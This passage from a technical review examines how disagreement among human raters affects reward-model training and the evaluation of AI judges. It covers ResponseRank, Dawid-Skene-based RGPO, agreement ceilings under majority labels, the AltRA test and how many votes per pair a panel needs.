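Predicting 50% every time therefore beats the benchmark whenever the average majority share is below 75%. That share is 63% in MultiPref and 74% in HelpSteer2, so beating the benchmark is weak evidence on these two datasets. It is stronger evidence on the Reddit summaries, where the average is 84%.

The benchmark makes sense for a developer who wants each reward model to give a definite ranking. The eight models also ranked new answers differently, so developers could use them to train language models that favor different kinds of answers. But the results do not show whether an ensemble predicts vote shares better than one Bradley-Terry model with soft labels. A developer also cannot assume that each model represents a real group of people, because many different ensembles fit the same anonymous votes.

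### Ranking comparisons by agreement

Kaufmann and colleagues use agreement between raters as a sign of how strong a preference is. Their method, ResponseRank, ranks whole comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest and trains the reward model to give larger score differences to the stronger ones.

Suppose the first of two comparisons shows the stronger preference. Let d₁ and d₂ be the score differences, each calculated as the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. The model's probability for this order is

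P = e^d₁ / (e^d₁ + e^d₂ + 1) × e^d₂ / (e^d₂ + 1)

The 1 represents an imaginary comparison that has a score difference of zero and always comes last. Including it pushes the real differences above zero, so the model also learns which answer won. With only one real comparison, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model.

If d₁ is 2 and d₂ is 0.5, the probability is 0.46 and the loss is 0.78. Swapping the two values lowers the probability to 0.14 and raises the loss to 1.93. A Bradley-Terry model would have the same total loss in both cases, because it doesn't compare one pair's score difference with another's.

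Training on ranked comparisons can help a model learn preference strength when the ranking is informative. In one simulation with known scores and 50 training comparisons, Kaufmann and colleagues ranked comparisons by how quickly each simulated rater responded. The correlation between true and learned score gaps was 0.68 with this ranking and 0.53 with Bradley-Terry.

They then trained reward models on MultiPref, using one randomly chosen vote per pair to decide which answer won. They tried several ways of ranking the comparisons and repeated each experiment 30 times with different training and test pairs. The table shows average scores on RewardBench 2, which tests reward models on prompts from outside MultiPref.

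| Basis for the ranking | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---:|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6 |
| Random order | 47.7 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| The rater's stated strength | 53.2 |
| Agreement among four raters | 55.6 |

Agreement improved the average score by 3.0 points over Bradley-Terry. Single runs varied by almost as much, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for Bradley-Terry and 2.3 for agreement, but over 30 runs each the difference between the averages is too large to be chance. Agreement also matched the full Bradley-Terry result with about 30% fewer pairs. Stated strength gained 0.6 points, which could be chance. Response time was no better than a random order, perhaps because the times recorded in MultiPref included raters explaining their choices and answering other questions.

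The 30 repetitions make this some of the strongest evidence that information about disagreement can improve a reward model. But the version with agreement used all four raters' votes, as a majority label would have, while the Bradley-Terry model used only one. The result therefore shows that one vote plus a measure of agreement is better than one vote alone, but not whether it is better than a majority label.

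#### Why the agreement score isn't a vote share

The agreement score counts a significant preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, subtracts the votes for the other answer, and divides by the number of raters. Four slight preferences for the same answer give 0.5, as do three significant preferences for it and one against.

That makes the score unsuitable as a soft label. Used as a probability, the four unanimous raters' score of 0.5 would represent an even split. Rescaling the score so that zero becomes 50% would raise the target to 75%, still far from their vote share of 100%. ResponseRank avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores.

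The order also loses information. A pair scores zero when two raters significantly prefer one answer and two significantly prefer the other, but it also scores zero when all four raters call it a tie. ResponseRank therefore treats a pair that sharply divides people as a weak preference, just as a Bradley-Terry model with soft labels does.

The random choice of votes adds another distortion. When three raters prefer A and one prefers B, the training vote is for B a quarter of the time. The agreement score measures consensus regardless of which vote was drawn, so in those cases the method treats B as strongly preferred. The method improved the reward model despite these errors, which suggests that a version without them could do better.

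### Dawid-Skene before preference training

The methods so far either keep the individual votes or measure how far they agree. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (July 2026) instead uses Dawid-Skene to infer one label per pair and then trains a language model directly on those labels, a method called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO).

RGPO first fits a Dawid-Skene model with three possible true labels: A is better, B is better, or the answers are tied. It drops every pair for which a tie is the most probable label. For the rest, it calculates how far the raters agree, giving more weight to those with higher estimated accuracy and ignoring votes for a tie. If P is the weighted share for A, the agreement s is

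s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

This is 1 when the raters are unanimous and 0 when they are evenly split. The pair's loss is then multiplied by

weight = ½ × (tanh(s) + 1)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises from 0 to 0.76 as s goes from 0 to 1. A unanimous pair therefore gets a weight of 0.88, a 3–1 vote among equally reliable raters gets 0.59, and an even split gets 0.50. By this formula, an evenly split pair counts more than half as much as a unanimous one, although the paper describes the weight for contested pairs as minimal.

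The experiments combined RGPO with three training objectives. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. SimPO does not use the starting model and averages each answer's log probability over its length. IPO trains the model toward a fixed gap between the two answers. The baselines used the same objectives with labels from an unweighted vote.

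The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers to 805 prompts with those of an older GPT-4 model. The figures are length-corrected win rates, since language models acting as judges tend to favour long answers. The first number in each cell is the baseline and the second is RGPO.

| Dataset and starting model | DPO | SimPO | IPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MultiPref, Llama-3-8B | 35.6 → 38.3 | 60.5 → 63.3 | 42.0 → 42.9 |
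| MultiPref, Qwen2.5-7B | 50.8 → 52.0 | 73.1 → 80.1 | 54.6 → 55.8 |
| HelpSteer2, Llama-3-8B | 28.8 → 31.8 | 28.6 → 40.3 | 38.7 → 38.8 |
| HelpSteer2, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.3 → 46.4 | 31.0 → 38.5 | 47.6 → 48.2 |

All twelve win rates rose, by an average of 2.3 points with DPO, 7.2 with SimPO and 0.7 with IPO. The paper also reports win rates without the length correction and results on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts for which a language model also judges the responses. Across the three measures, 32 of 36 results improved. Fifteen of the improvements were statistically significant, ten of them with SimPO.

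Some of the largest gains only recover performance that models lost when trained on ordinary labels. Before any preference training, Llama-3-8B had an uncorrected win rate of 31.6%. SimPO with ordinary HelpSteer2 labels reduced this to 12.3%, and RGPO brought it back to only 25.6%. Qwen2.5-7B had a length-corrected win rate of 49.1% before preference training, higher than any of its HelpSteer2 results in the table.

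#### Better labels or fewer contested pairs

To find out which part of RGPO helped, the paper tested the parts separately with DPO, Llama-3-8B and MultiPref.

| Labels | Weights | AlpacaEval 2, corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Unweighted vote | Equal | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Unweighted vote | By agreement | 35.8 | 42.5 |
| Unweighted vote, unsure raters removed | Equal | 36.1 | 45.2 |
| Dawid-Skene | Equal | 37.5 | 45.4 |
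| Dawid-Skene | By agreement | 38.3 | 46.6 |

Most of the gain came with the Dawid-Skene labels. Giving less weight to contested pairs made little difference on its own. Using s itself as the weight, which gives evenly split pairs a weight of zero, lowered the AlpacaEval 2 result to 35.5, no better than ordinary DPO.

The Dawid-Skene labels also changed which pairs the language model was trained on. An unweighted vote labelled 12% of MultiPref pairs as ties, while Dawid-Skene labelled 29%. In HelpSteer2 the share rose from 12% to 32%. Both methods dropped their ties, so on MultiPref the baseline trained on 9,177 pairs and RGPO on 7,424, or 19% fewer. Training time per epoch fell by the same 19%. The smaller dataset is enough to explain this, though the paper credits cleaner training signals.

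The gain could therefore come from better labels or from leaving out doubtful pairs. To separate these explanations, a developer would need to drop the same number of pairs by a simple rule, such as dropping those with the smallest vote margins, and keep majority labels for the rest. The closest test in the paper removed votes from raters who said they weren't confident or were guessing. This removed only 4% of the votes, yet the Arena-Hard result rose to within 0.2 points of that for Dawid-Skene labels with equal weights.

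The HelpSteer2 results also suggest that dropping pairs may matter more than identifying reliable raters. The dataset doesn't record who cast which vote, and Zhang and colleagues report that about 1,000 people took part. RGPO treats a vote's position in the list as the rater's identity, so it estimates the accuracy of six "raters", most of which must combine votes from many people. The gains with DPO were still slightly larger than on MultiPref, where the identities are real.

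The paper argues that the six positions still carry useful information because their votes follow different patterns. For example, the fourth and fifth show larger gaps between the two answers' scores. But HelpSteer2 added a fourth and fifth rater only when the first three disagreed widely, so those positions contain votes on unusually contested items. The larger gaps may reflect those items rather than the raters.

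#### What the three labels leave out

The paper says that RGPO's reliability scores account for how difficult a comparison is, but Dawid-Skene assumes that each rater's error rates are the same on every pair. The tie label may partly make up for this. If raters often split on some pairs, the model can fit those votes by putting the pairs in a class where votes for A and B are both common. The "tie" class could then contain pairs that people disagree about as well as pairs that they find equal.

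A model that assumes each rater has a fixed error rate can also go wrong when raters have different specialities. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes a case with two types of item, in which Dawid-Skene gives most weight to people who are experts on only one type and then mislabels the other. Majority voting does better in this case. MultiPref could have the same problem, since a rater who judges code well may be no better than others at judging poems.

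In one of the paper's examples, four raters split evenly over two lists of ways to keep food warm. Dawid-Skene chose the first list, and the pair went into training with that list as the winner. That is sensible if the two raters who preferred it have a record of being more careful, but if the four simply have different tastes, the single label records a preference where the raters were evenly split.

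The benchmarks can't show which is right, because language models judged all the answers. A higher win rate means these judges preferred the answers, but the people whose votes RGPO overruled or dropped might not. The paper also lists only one random seed for training. In the ResponseRank experiments, repeated runs of the same method typically differed by 2 to 5 points on RewardBench 2, so one run is weak evidence of a gain of a point or two.

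### The missing comparison

There appears to be no published study that trains reward models on majority, latent-class and item-response labels from the same votes. Wullschleger and colleagues compare majority voting, Dawid-Skene and GLAD, but as baselines for inferring labels. A method can infer more accurate labels without producing a better reward model, particularly if its labels differ from another method's on only a few pairs.

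MultiPref would allow such a study, because it has four votes per pair and identifies the raters. Each method would have to train on the same pairs, so that a gain couldn't come from dropping the difficult ones. The study should also include a reward model trained on vote shares, since it uses all four votes without estimating anything about the raters. The tests would need to score the models against individual votes from people who didn't label the training data, because a test against majority labels would favour the model trained on those labels.

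## What can an evaluation claim when its reference answer is a majority vote?

Developers check reward models and AI judges by counting how often they pick the same answer as people, usually the answer most raters chose. On some test sets, the highest score any judge could get on a choice between two answers is only 65%.

### The ceiling on agreement

Suppose that on every comparison in a test set, 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and a judge always picks A. The judge agrees with a single rater 60% of the time, with the majority of three raters 64.8% of the time, and with the majority of five 68.3% of the time, although the judge hasn't changed. These are also the highest expected agreement rates any judge could reach, because the two answers don't show which panels will happen to favour B.

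The table compares this judge with people who vote for A with a probability of 60%.

| Who is compared with the label | One rater | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judge that always picks A | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| Person outside the panel | 52% | 53.0% | 53.7% |
| Member of the panel | – | 76.0% | 70.2% |

Panel members agree with the majority so often because their own votes help decide it. A study that used panel members as its human baseline would rank the best possible judge below people who are worse at predicting the majority label. A fair baseline needs raters whose votes didn't count towards that label.

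Leaving out divided panels also raises the score. The same judge matches the raters 77% of the time on comparisons where all three agree. *Jawboning the Fed* (2026) similarly notes that its own test of AI labels kept only articles on which at least two human raters agreed, which selects easier cases and mechanically inflates accuracy.

In practice, evaluators don't know how divided people are on each comparison. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *ALTRA-TEST* that without knowing the ceiling, it is unclear whether a given score is good or poor. Agreement between raters narrows it down. If a share p of people prefers the more popular answer, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², while the best judge agrees with one rater with probability p. When two raters agree at an average rate a across a test set, the ceiling for agreement with a single rater therefore lies between

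a and ½ × (1 + √(2a − 1))

The upper value applies if people split in the same proportion on every comparison. The lower value applies if they are unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest. In the example, two people agree 52% of the time (a) and the upper value is 60%, so a judge can agree with people more often than they agree with one another.

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tests AI answers for undesirable behaviour. Two people gave the same label 88.9% of the time, which puts the ceiling for a judge's agreement with individual raters between 88.9% and 94.1%. The AI judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time. But the 88.9% figure comes from only 90 items and has a margin of error of about 6.5 points, so the judge could be at the ceiling or well below it.

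### Matching the majority

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) measured the effect of a majority reference on real labels in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and asked a yes-or-no question about each text, such as whether it contains moral rhetoric. Thirteen language models and the three researchers labelled the texts independently. Comparing the same model labels with the majority of the three people, instead of with each person, raised Krippendorff's alpha by 0.08 on average. Replacing single models with a majority of models raised it by 0.07. The researchers warn that higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean more accurate labels, since a majority can override a defensible minority reading.

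Their results also show that the models matched the majority label much less often when the panel was divided. Their test held out one panel member at a time and measured how often the models agreed with that person. In the seven studies with higher human agreement, the rate was about 89% when the other two members agreed with each other and 66% when they disagreed. When the other two disagree, the held-out vote decides the majority, so 66% is also how often the models matched the majority label on divided texts. Since 565 of these studies' 700 texts were unanimous, the two rates imply that the models matched about 93% of unanimous labels.

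The same contrast appears in a test of an AI grader that flags inappropriate agreement with users. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) report that the grader matched the human majority on 251 of 269 unanimous items (93%) and on 22 of 28 items with a 2–1 vote (79%). The three human raters had discussed their conflicts before settling on final labels, so independent votes would probably have split more often.

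Of the grader's 24 mismatches with the majority vote, 18 were on items where the raters were unanimous. In all 24, the grader flagged an answer that the majority had not. It flagged 51.8% of answers, compared with 43.8% for the majority, so despite its 92% accuracy, it has a bias of 8 percentage points in the rate it is supposed to measure. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later use the grader to show that putting a user's profile before the question raises inappropriate agreement by 7 points. That comparison holds only if the grader's bias is about the same with and without a profile.

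A majority vote among three raters can also reflect the opinion of only two. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), the author and one clinician agreed so closely that the majority label followed the author's. The paper therefore used the labels of two independent clinicians as its main reference. Its AI judges were more lenient than these clinicians.

An evaluation can still support the claim that a judge matches the majority, as long as it reports whose majority and how large the panels were. It should also report scores for unanimous and divided panels separately, the direction of the mismatches, and the score of a person outside the panel.

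### AI judges on pairs that divide people

Zhang and colleagues tested whether an AI judge calls a tie when people disagree. They used the judging instructions from Arena-Hard, which allow ties, and counted how often the judge named a winner.

| Type of pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| No rater opposed the majority's choice | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most raters called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
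| Raters' preferences diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Raters had strong, opposite preferences | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge called more ties when people found the answers equal, but it named a winner as often when people disagreed about which answer was better as when they agreed. Zhang and colleagues argue that an ideal judge would call the divisive pairs ties, but that depends on the judge's purpose. If 70% of people prefer A, a judge asked to predict the majority should name A. The table doesn't show whether the judge picked the answer that most raters preferred. The results do show that a reader can't tell from the verdict whether people disagreed.

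Using a majority vote as the reference matters more when evaluators add up verdicts to compare two systems. Suppose system A complies with a certain kind of request, system B refuses, and 60% of people prefer compliance on each request. B wins 40% of comparisons when one randomly chosen rater decides each, 35% when a majority of three decides, and 32% when a majority of five decides. If an AI judge always picks the majority's favourite, B wins none, even though 40% of people prefer its answers. A system that follows a consistent policy on divisive requests can therefore lose every comparison on them.

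Zhang and colleagues found such one-sided verdicts. On MultiPref pairs where people's preferences diverged and only one answer complied, the complying answer won 68% of the time and lost 18%. When both answers refused, the judge favoured some kinds of refusal over others. Refusals that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time against refusals that didn't, and those that prescribed a solution won 74%. Refusals that plainly stated an inability to comply won only 22%.

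Zhang and colleagues also looked at ambiguous prompts, where a system can ask what the user meant or answer several interpretations at once. The judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to requests for clarification. They call these patterns bias because they regard both strategies as equally valid. But they don't report what share of people preferred each strategy, so we can't tell whether the judge is reproducing a human majority or departing from one.

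A smaller check used WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests with an AI judge. Zhang and colleagues ran their score-distribution reward model on answers from the five top-ranked systems and read the 50 prompts it predicted would be most divisive. In 21 of them, some systems complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred the complying answer. Another eight prompts were ambiguous. A system asked for clarification in six of these and lost in five. With only six cases, the true loss rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The check shows how the judge treats refusals and requests for clarification, but it doesn't measure how divided users would be, because no people voted on these answers.

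Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. This would stop a judge from penalising a system for its refusal policy, but the benchmark would no longer assess that policy. Evaluators who do this should publish the removed prompts and the rule for selecting them.

### Matching a typical rater

Evaluators can claim that a judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another, rather than that it matches the majority. Nakamura and colleagues make this claim for recent language models. In the studies with higher human agreement, alpha between people was 0.61, and alpha between models and people was 0.47 to 0.64 for every model except the oldest. In the other seven studies, the corresponding figures were 0.28 between people and 0.29 to 0.44 between models and people. The models also disagreed with one another mostly on the texts that divided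 people, which is stronger evidence than similar averages alone.

The three people had no training and no chance to discuss difficult cases, so the human baseline is probably lower than a trained team's. Clearer instructions for one of the 14 studies raised agreement between people (alpha) from 0.27 to 0.64 and also helped most of the recent models. So a judge can match typical raters partly because the instructions are unclear to both.

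Small samples further weaken what an evaluation can claim. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), kappa was 0.395 between two people and 0.405 to 0.469 between a person and the AI judge. The paper concludes that the main problem is ambiguous labels rather than systematic failure by the judge. But the kappa between the two people comes from only 30 items, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7.

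Both sides of the comparison must also use the same number of raters. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) had three people and three AI judges rate 200 answers. The median human rating and the median AI rating had a correlation of 0.85, which looks better than the average correlation of 0.77 between two people or 0.79 between two AI judges. But combining ratings removes some of the noise. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average of three ratings with a correlation of r:

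3r / (1 + 2r)

The reliability of the group average is 0.91 for the people and 0.92 for the AI judges. If both groups responded to the same qualities, their averages would have a correlation of about 0.91, and medians behave similarly. The observed correlation of 0.85 corresponds to roughly 0.73 between one person and one AI judge, slightly lower than the correlation between two people.

#### The AltRA test

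Omar and colleagues designed the AltRA test to check whether a model can replace one typical rater. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and k human votes for each. It then replaces one vote per item with the model's and compares alpha before and after. The model passes if alpha falls by less than a set margin in at least 95% of the samples:

margin = 0.1 × (3 / k) × (1 − human alpha)

The factor 3/k is there because one vote matters less on a larger panel. A panel of three has three pairs of raters, and replacing one rater affects two of those pairs. A panel of ten has 45 pairs, and replacing one rater affects nine.

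For example, suppose two people disagree 36% of the time, the model disagrees with a person 44% of the time, and chance disagreement is 50%. Human alpha is 0.28. Adding the model lowers it to 0.17 on panels of three and to 0.25 on panels of ten. The model fails in both cases because these drops of 0.11 and 0.03 exceed the margins of 0.072 and 0.022. Without the factor 3/k, it would pass on panels of ten because the nine human votes dilute its errors.

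Suppose a model uses each label as often as people do. With enough items, it passes under the margin when it disagrees with people less than 1.15 times as often as they disagree with one another, regardless of panel size.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets with panels of three. Models passed in 35% of the 201 model-dataset combinations, and in 47% when each combination used the best of up to five prompting methods. The second figure is somewhat inflated, because several attempts on the same data give a model more chances to pass by luck. On MultiPref, alpha among the human raters was 0.28. Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.33, while adding Llama 3.1 8B lowered it to 0.12.

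Images with known correct labels made it possible to check the test itself. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works for questions with a correct answer, but the test can't detect errors that the model shares with the raters.

A model can pass without voting like a typical person. If 80% of people prefer one answer on every comparison, two people disagree 32% of the time, while a judge that always picks the popular answer disagrees with a person only 20% of the time. That judge raises alpha and passes easily, although it never votes with the minority. In simulations with two groups of raters, models that followed the larger group usually passed, but those that followed a much smaller group rarely did, even when they made fewer errors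 than the people.

Omar and colleagues therefore also ran the test within each of 13 demographic groups in DICES-350, a dataset of safety ratings for AI conversations. Four models passed with all raters pooled, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three failed narrowly among Latinx raters, and a model tested 13 times is more likely to fail at least once by chance. For researchers without group labels, they propose an equivalence test, which also fails a model that raises agreement by more than the margin.

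The test is unreliable when human raters barely agree. With a human alpha below 0.05, a simulated model that labelled items at random passed 62% to 92% of the time. It never passed when alpha was above 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend an alpha of at least 0.2. MultiPref meets that standard, but most of the other datasets in their study that record preferences between AI outputs don't. Anyone claiming that a judge matches a typical rater should therefore report the human alpha, the panel size and the margin, as well as results by group if the judge is supposed to represent different people.

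### Whether one system beats another

Comparing two systems adds a problem that a single judge's accuracy doesn't reveal. Each rater has habits, such as a liking for short answers, that can favour the same system on every prompt. If K raters each judge N comparisons, and prompts don't differ in how much they favour a system, the variance of the measured win rate is

V_rater / K + V_vote / (N × K)

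V_rater is the variance between raters' own long-run win rates for a system, and V_vote is the remaining variance of a single vote. Collecting more comparisons per rater reduces only the error that comes from V_vote. Suppose two systems are equally good overall, but raters' own win rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If three raters judge 1,000 comparisons each, the win rate has a standard error of 5.8 points. If thirty raters judge 100 each, the total is still 3,000 votes, but the standard error is 2.0 points. Treating all the votes as independent gives 0.9 points in both cases, so an evaluation could easily find a winner because of who was on the panel.

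Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) studied this effect with real safety ratings in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They simulated two systems by resampling human ratings. System A's labels came from a fresh draw of raters, and system B's from a similar draw with up to 40% of the labels changed at random. A good test should find that A matches the human reference better.

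The raters were sampled in three ways. Item-by-item sampling picks new raters for every item, so a rater's habits don't carry over from one item to the next. Shared-rater sampling uses one set of raters for all items, which requires a dataset like DICES-350, where the same 123 people rated every item. Batch sampling picks a set of raters for each batch of items and suits the Toxicity dataset, where the same people rated 20 comments at a time.

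The table shows the smallest number of ratings that gave a significant result when 30% of B's labels were changed. Accuracy compares the most common label for each item, while the other measure compares the shares of raters who chose each label.

| Dataset and measure | Item by item | Raters tracked across items |
|---|---|---|
| DICES-350, accuracy | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item |
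| DICES-350, shares | 1,000 ratings, 40 per item | 1,000 ratings, 100 per item |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 500 ratings, 1 per item | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item |
| Toxicity, shares | 500 ratings, 9 per item | 1,000 ratings, 20 per item |

Tracking raters made the results less certain throughout. Even where the required number of ratings stayed at 5,000, the p-value rose from 0.019 to 0.045. The exact sizes of the changes are less reliable. Pandita and colleagues tried only nine rating totals, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500, so the apparent fivefold increase could be anything from twofold to tenfold. The number of ratings per item is whichever gave the lowest p-value, and chance can shift it from 40 to 100.

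AltRA also draws votes item by item and ignores who cast them. In simulations where raters had personal biases, this did little harm. Models worse than the people passed at most 2% of the time, even when the same six people labelled all 200 items. This is probably because the panels with and without the model share most of their raters, so the raters' habits largely cancel out, which they don't in a plain win rate.

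#### Modelling the judges

If the records identify the raters, evaluators can estimate their habits along with the systems' quality. am-ELO, for example, does this with a discrimination parameter for each voter. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) propose a broader model for AI judges in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*:

P(A preferred to B by judge r) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + γ + λ_A,r − λ_B,r)

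θ is a system's quality, γ is the advantage of appearing first, and λ is the judge's affinity for a particular system. They add a term for answer length and a separate position bias for each judge. They also fit a many-facet Rasch model to numerical scores for the same systems, so both kinds of data inform the quality estimates.

Their main argument is that more data can't remove a judge's bias. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, they estimate γ at −0.165. At that value, a system that always appears first against an equally good opponent wins 45.9% of the time. The 10-point margin of error with 100 comparisons hides this bias, but with 10,000 comparisons the margin shrinks to 1 point and the system appears significantly worse. Showing every pair in both orders would fix this problem, but not a judge's preference for long answers or for its own developer's models.

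The MT-Bench results are less convincing than the argument. The printed 95% interval for γ runs from −0.253 to +0.076, which includes zero. It also isn't centred on the estimate, so the upper limit may be missing a minus sign. GPT-4's estimated affinity for its own developer's models is 0.411, enough to turn an even contest into 60–40, but the paper gives no interval for it. If GPT-4 is the only judge, the data can't separate this affinity from real quality, because raising the quality of all its developer's models by 0.411 would give the same predictions. The correction is also puzzling, because removing a bias towards these models should lower their scores, but the paper reports that those scores rose most.

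The corrected and uncorrected rankings have a Kendall correlation of 0.80, so they order one in ten pairs of systems differently. No outside reference shows which order is right. Whether to correct for length depends partly on what the evaluation is meant to measure, since some people do prefer longer answers. A corrected ranking supports the claim that one system is better at equal length, while an uncorrected one reflects which answers the judges preferred as written.

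An evaluation that claims one system beats another needs to report an uncertainty estimate computed by resampling both raters and prompts, the number of distinct raters, and how many comparisons each rater judged. If it corrects for rater effects, it should report the ranking before and after the correction.

### Matching the distribution of opinion

To match the distribution of opinion, a judge has to give a probability or produce many verdicts whose proportions match the human vote shares, so it can't always name the majority's favourite.

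Small panels set a limit here too. If the true share is 60%, the average squared distance between it and the share in a panel of three is 0.24 / 3, or 0.08. A judge that correctly predicts 60% still gets this error, while one that predicts 50% gets 0.09. The two look almost equally good, although only one is right. Evaluators can remove the part that comes from the panel by subtracting

s(1 − s) / (k − 1)

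from the squared error of each comparison, where s is the observed vote share and k is the number of independent votes. The correction is 0.11 for a 2–1 vote and zero for a unanimous one, and it averages 0.08 in this example. The two judges' corrected errors are then 0 and 0.01 on average, though it takes many comparisons to measure such a small difference. An evaluation of this kind should report the corrected error, the panel size and the score of a simple baseline such as predicting 50% every time.

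Pandita and colleagues' results suggest that comparing distributions can also distinguish systems with fewer ratings. When they tracked the raters in DICES-350 and changed 20% of system B's labels, comparing the share of ratings each label received separated the two systems with 2,500 ratings, while accuracy on the most common label failed to do so even with 50,000.

However, those 2,500 ratings covered only 25 conversations, with 100 ratings each. That was enough because the simulation spread system B's errors at random over all the ratings. A real system may fail on only a few topics, and 25 conversations could easily miss them.

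## How many raters, and which questions, does a small panel need?

Suppose a developer can pay for 30,000 votes and must choose between collecting one vote on each of 30,000 pairs, three on each of 10,000 pairs, or ten on each of 3,000 pairs. Suppose also that people split 60–40 on a fifth of the pairs and 90–10 on the rest, and that systems A and B each wrote the more popular answer in half the pairs of each kind.

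| | One vote on 30,000 pairs | Three votes on 10,000 pairs | Ten votes on 3,000 pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard error of the average preference for A | 0.3 points | 0.4 points | 0.7 points |
| Standard error of a 60% vote share on one pair | 49 points | 28 points | 15 points |
| Pairs flagged as closely divided | – | 3,600 | 661 |
| Flagged pairs that really split 60–40 | – | 40% | 75% |
| Times two raters judge the same pair | 0 | 30,000 | 135,000 |

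The first row follows from

variance = V_pairs / n + V_vote / (n × k)

Here n is the number of pairs and k is the number of votes on each. V_pairs is the variance of the true vote shares across pairs (0.13 in this example), and V_vote is the average variance of a single vote around its pair's true share (0.12). Since n × k is always 30,000, only the first term changes, and it is smallest with the most pairs. All three designs measure the average well if enough different people vote.

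For a single pair, the standard error of a 60% vote share from k raters is √(0.24 / k), which is 28 percentage points for three raters, 22 for five and 15 for ten. A panel of three therefore gives little information about how divided people are on any one pair.

To find the closely divided pairs, the developer could collect three votes per pair and flag every split, or collect ten and flag every pair with at least three dissenters. The first method finds more of them (1,440 against 492) but also flags 2,160 pairs on which 90% of people agree. Collecting three votes first, and seven more only where those three split, works better than collecting ten on every pair. The budget then covers about 5,400 pairs. This method finds about 690 of the closely divided ones, and 76% of the pairs it flags are closely divided. The developer must then weight the data by pair rather than by vote, or the contested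 pairs will count too much.

For training a reward model, the theory of Cheng and colleagues gives no reason to prefer any of the three designs if the developer keeps every vote, because the variance of the learned direction then depends on the total number of votes. With majority labels, the variance is about 1.7 times as high with three votes per pair as with one, and about 3.2 times as high with ten. But the theory assumes a correct model of the raters and enough pairs to cover all the relevant features. Real prompts vary so much that more pairs may help even if the developer keeps every vote.

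### More pairs or more votes

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, tested nearly the same choice. They trained AI judges to state the probability that a voter prefers answer B, using either 5,000 pairs with ten votes each or 50,000 pairs with one vote each. The votes came from a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in assigned roles such as a safety advocate or an everyday user.

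Single votes can teach a probability if the reward is right. A judge that stated a probability q received

reward = 1 − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a vote for B and 0 for a vote for A. If 70% of voters prefer B, stating 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, while stating 1 earns 0.70. The judge therefore does best by stating the true share, even though it never sees two votes on the same pair.

On 1,000 new pairs, the judges trained on single votes had a mean squared error of 0.076 with Gemma-2-9B and 0.089 with Qwen-2.5-7B. The better of two versions trained on ten votes per pair had errors of 0.097 and 0.103, respectively. Li and colleagues attribute the single-vote judges' lower error to the greater variety of prompts in their training data.

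The main comparison also changed the training method. The judges with ten votes learned to imitate text that contained the vote share, while the others used reinforcement learning. In a follow-up with Qwen, both kinds of judge used reinforcement learning, and the larger set of pairs still gave better results. But the listed settings are for a single pass through the data, so the judge with fewer pairs may have had only a tenth as many training steps.

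The simulated votes also limit what the result implies for human raters. If votes from one language model in different roles vary less than votes from different people, nine further votes on a pair add little, and the simulation will overstate the advantage of using more pairs.

Results from studies with human raters are mixed. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), one rating on each of n documents ranked machine translation systems more consistently than two ratings on each of n/2 documents. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), people checked explanations of what individual neurons in a neural network respond to. Two raters per input gave the lowest expected error for most budgets, but one was enough when the researchers could start from another model's predictions. A reward model could similarly reduce the need for a second vote, because it also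 learns from other pairs.

A developer can also distribute votes unevenly across examples. Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation*, collected several labels for a small subset of examples and offset these by labelling fewer examples overall. This improved results in judging whether one sentence implies another and in classifying the people and things a text mentions. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found in simulations of model comparisons that the better use of extra votes depends on the measure.

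### Matching vote shares and ranking disagreement

In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) asked how many votes per item a model needs to learn about disagreement. The data were 3,113 sentence pairs of the kind Kohli also gave to AI judges. Each pair had 100 human votes, each for one of three labels. Kohli drew smaller panels from these votes, trained a language model on the resulting soft labels, and tested it on new sentence pairs.

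One measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the predicted shares are from those of the hundred people. The other is the correlation between the model's uncertainty and human disagreement, which shows whether the model can rank items from clear to contested. The table gives the percentage of the possible improvement that each panel size achieved, where 0% matches a model trained on majority labels and 100% matches a model trained on all hundred votes as soft labels.

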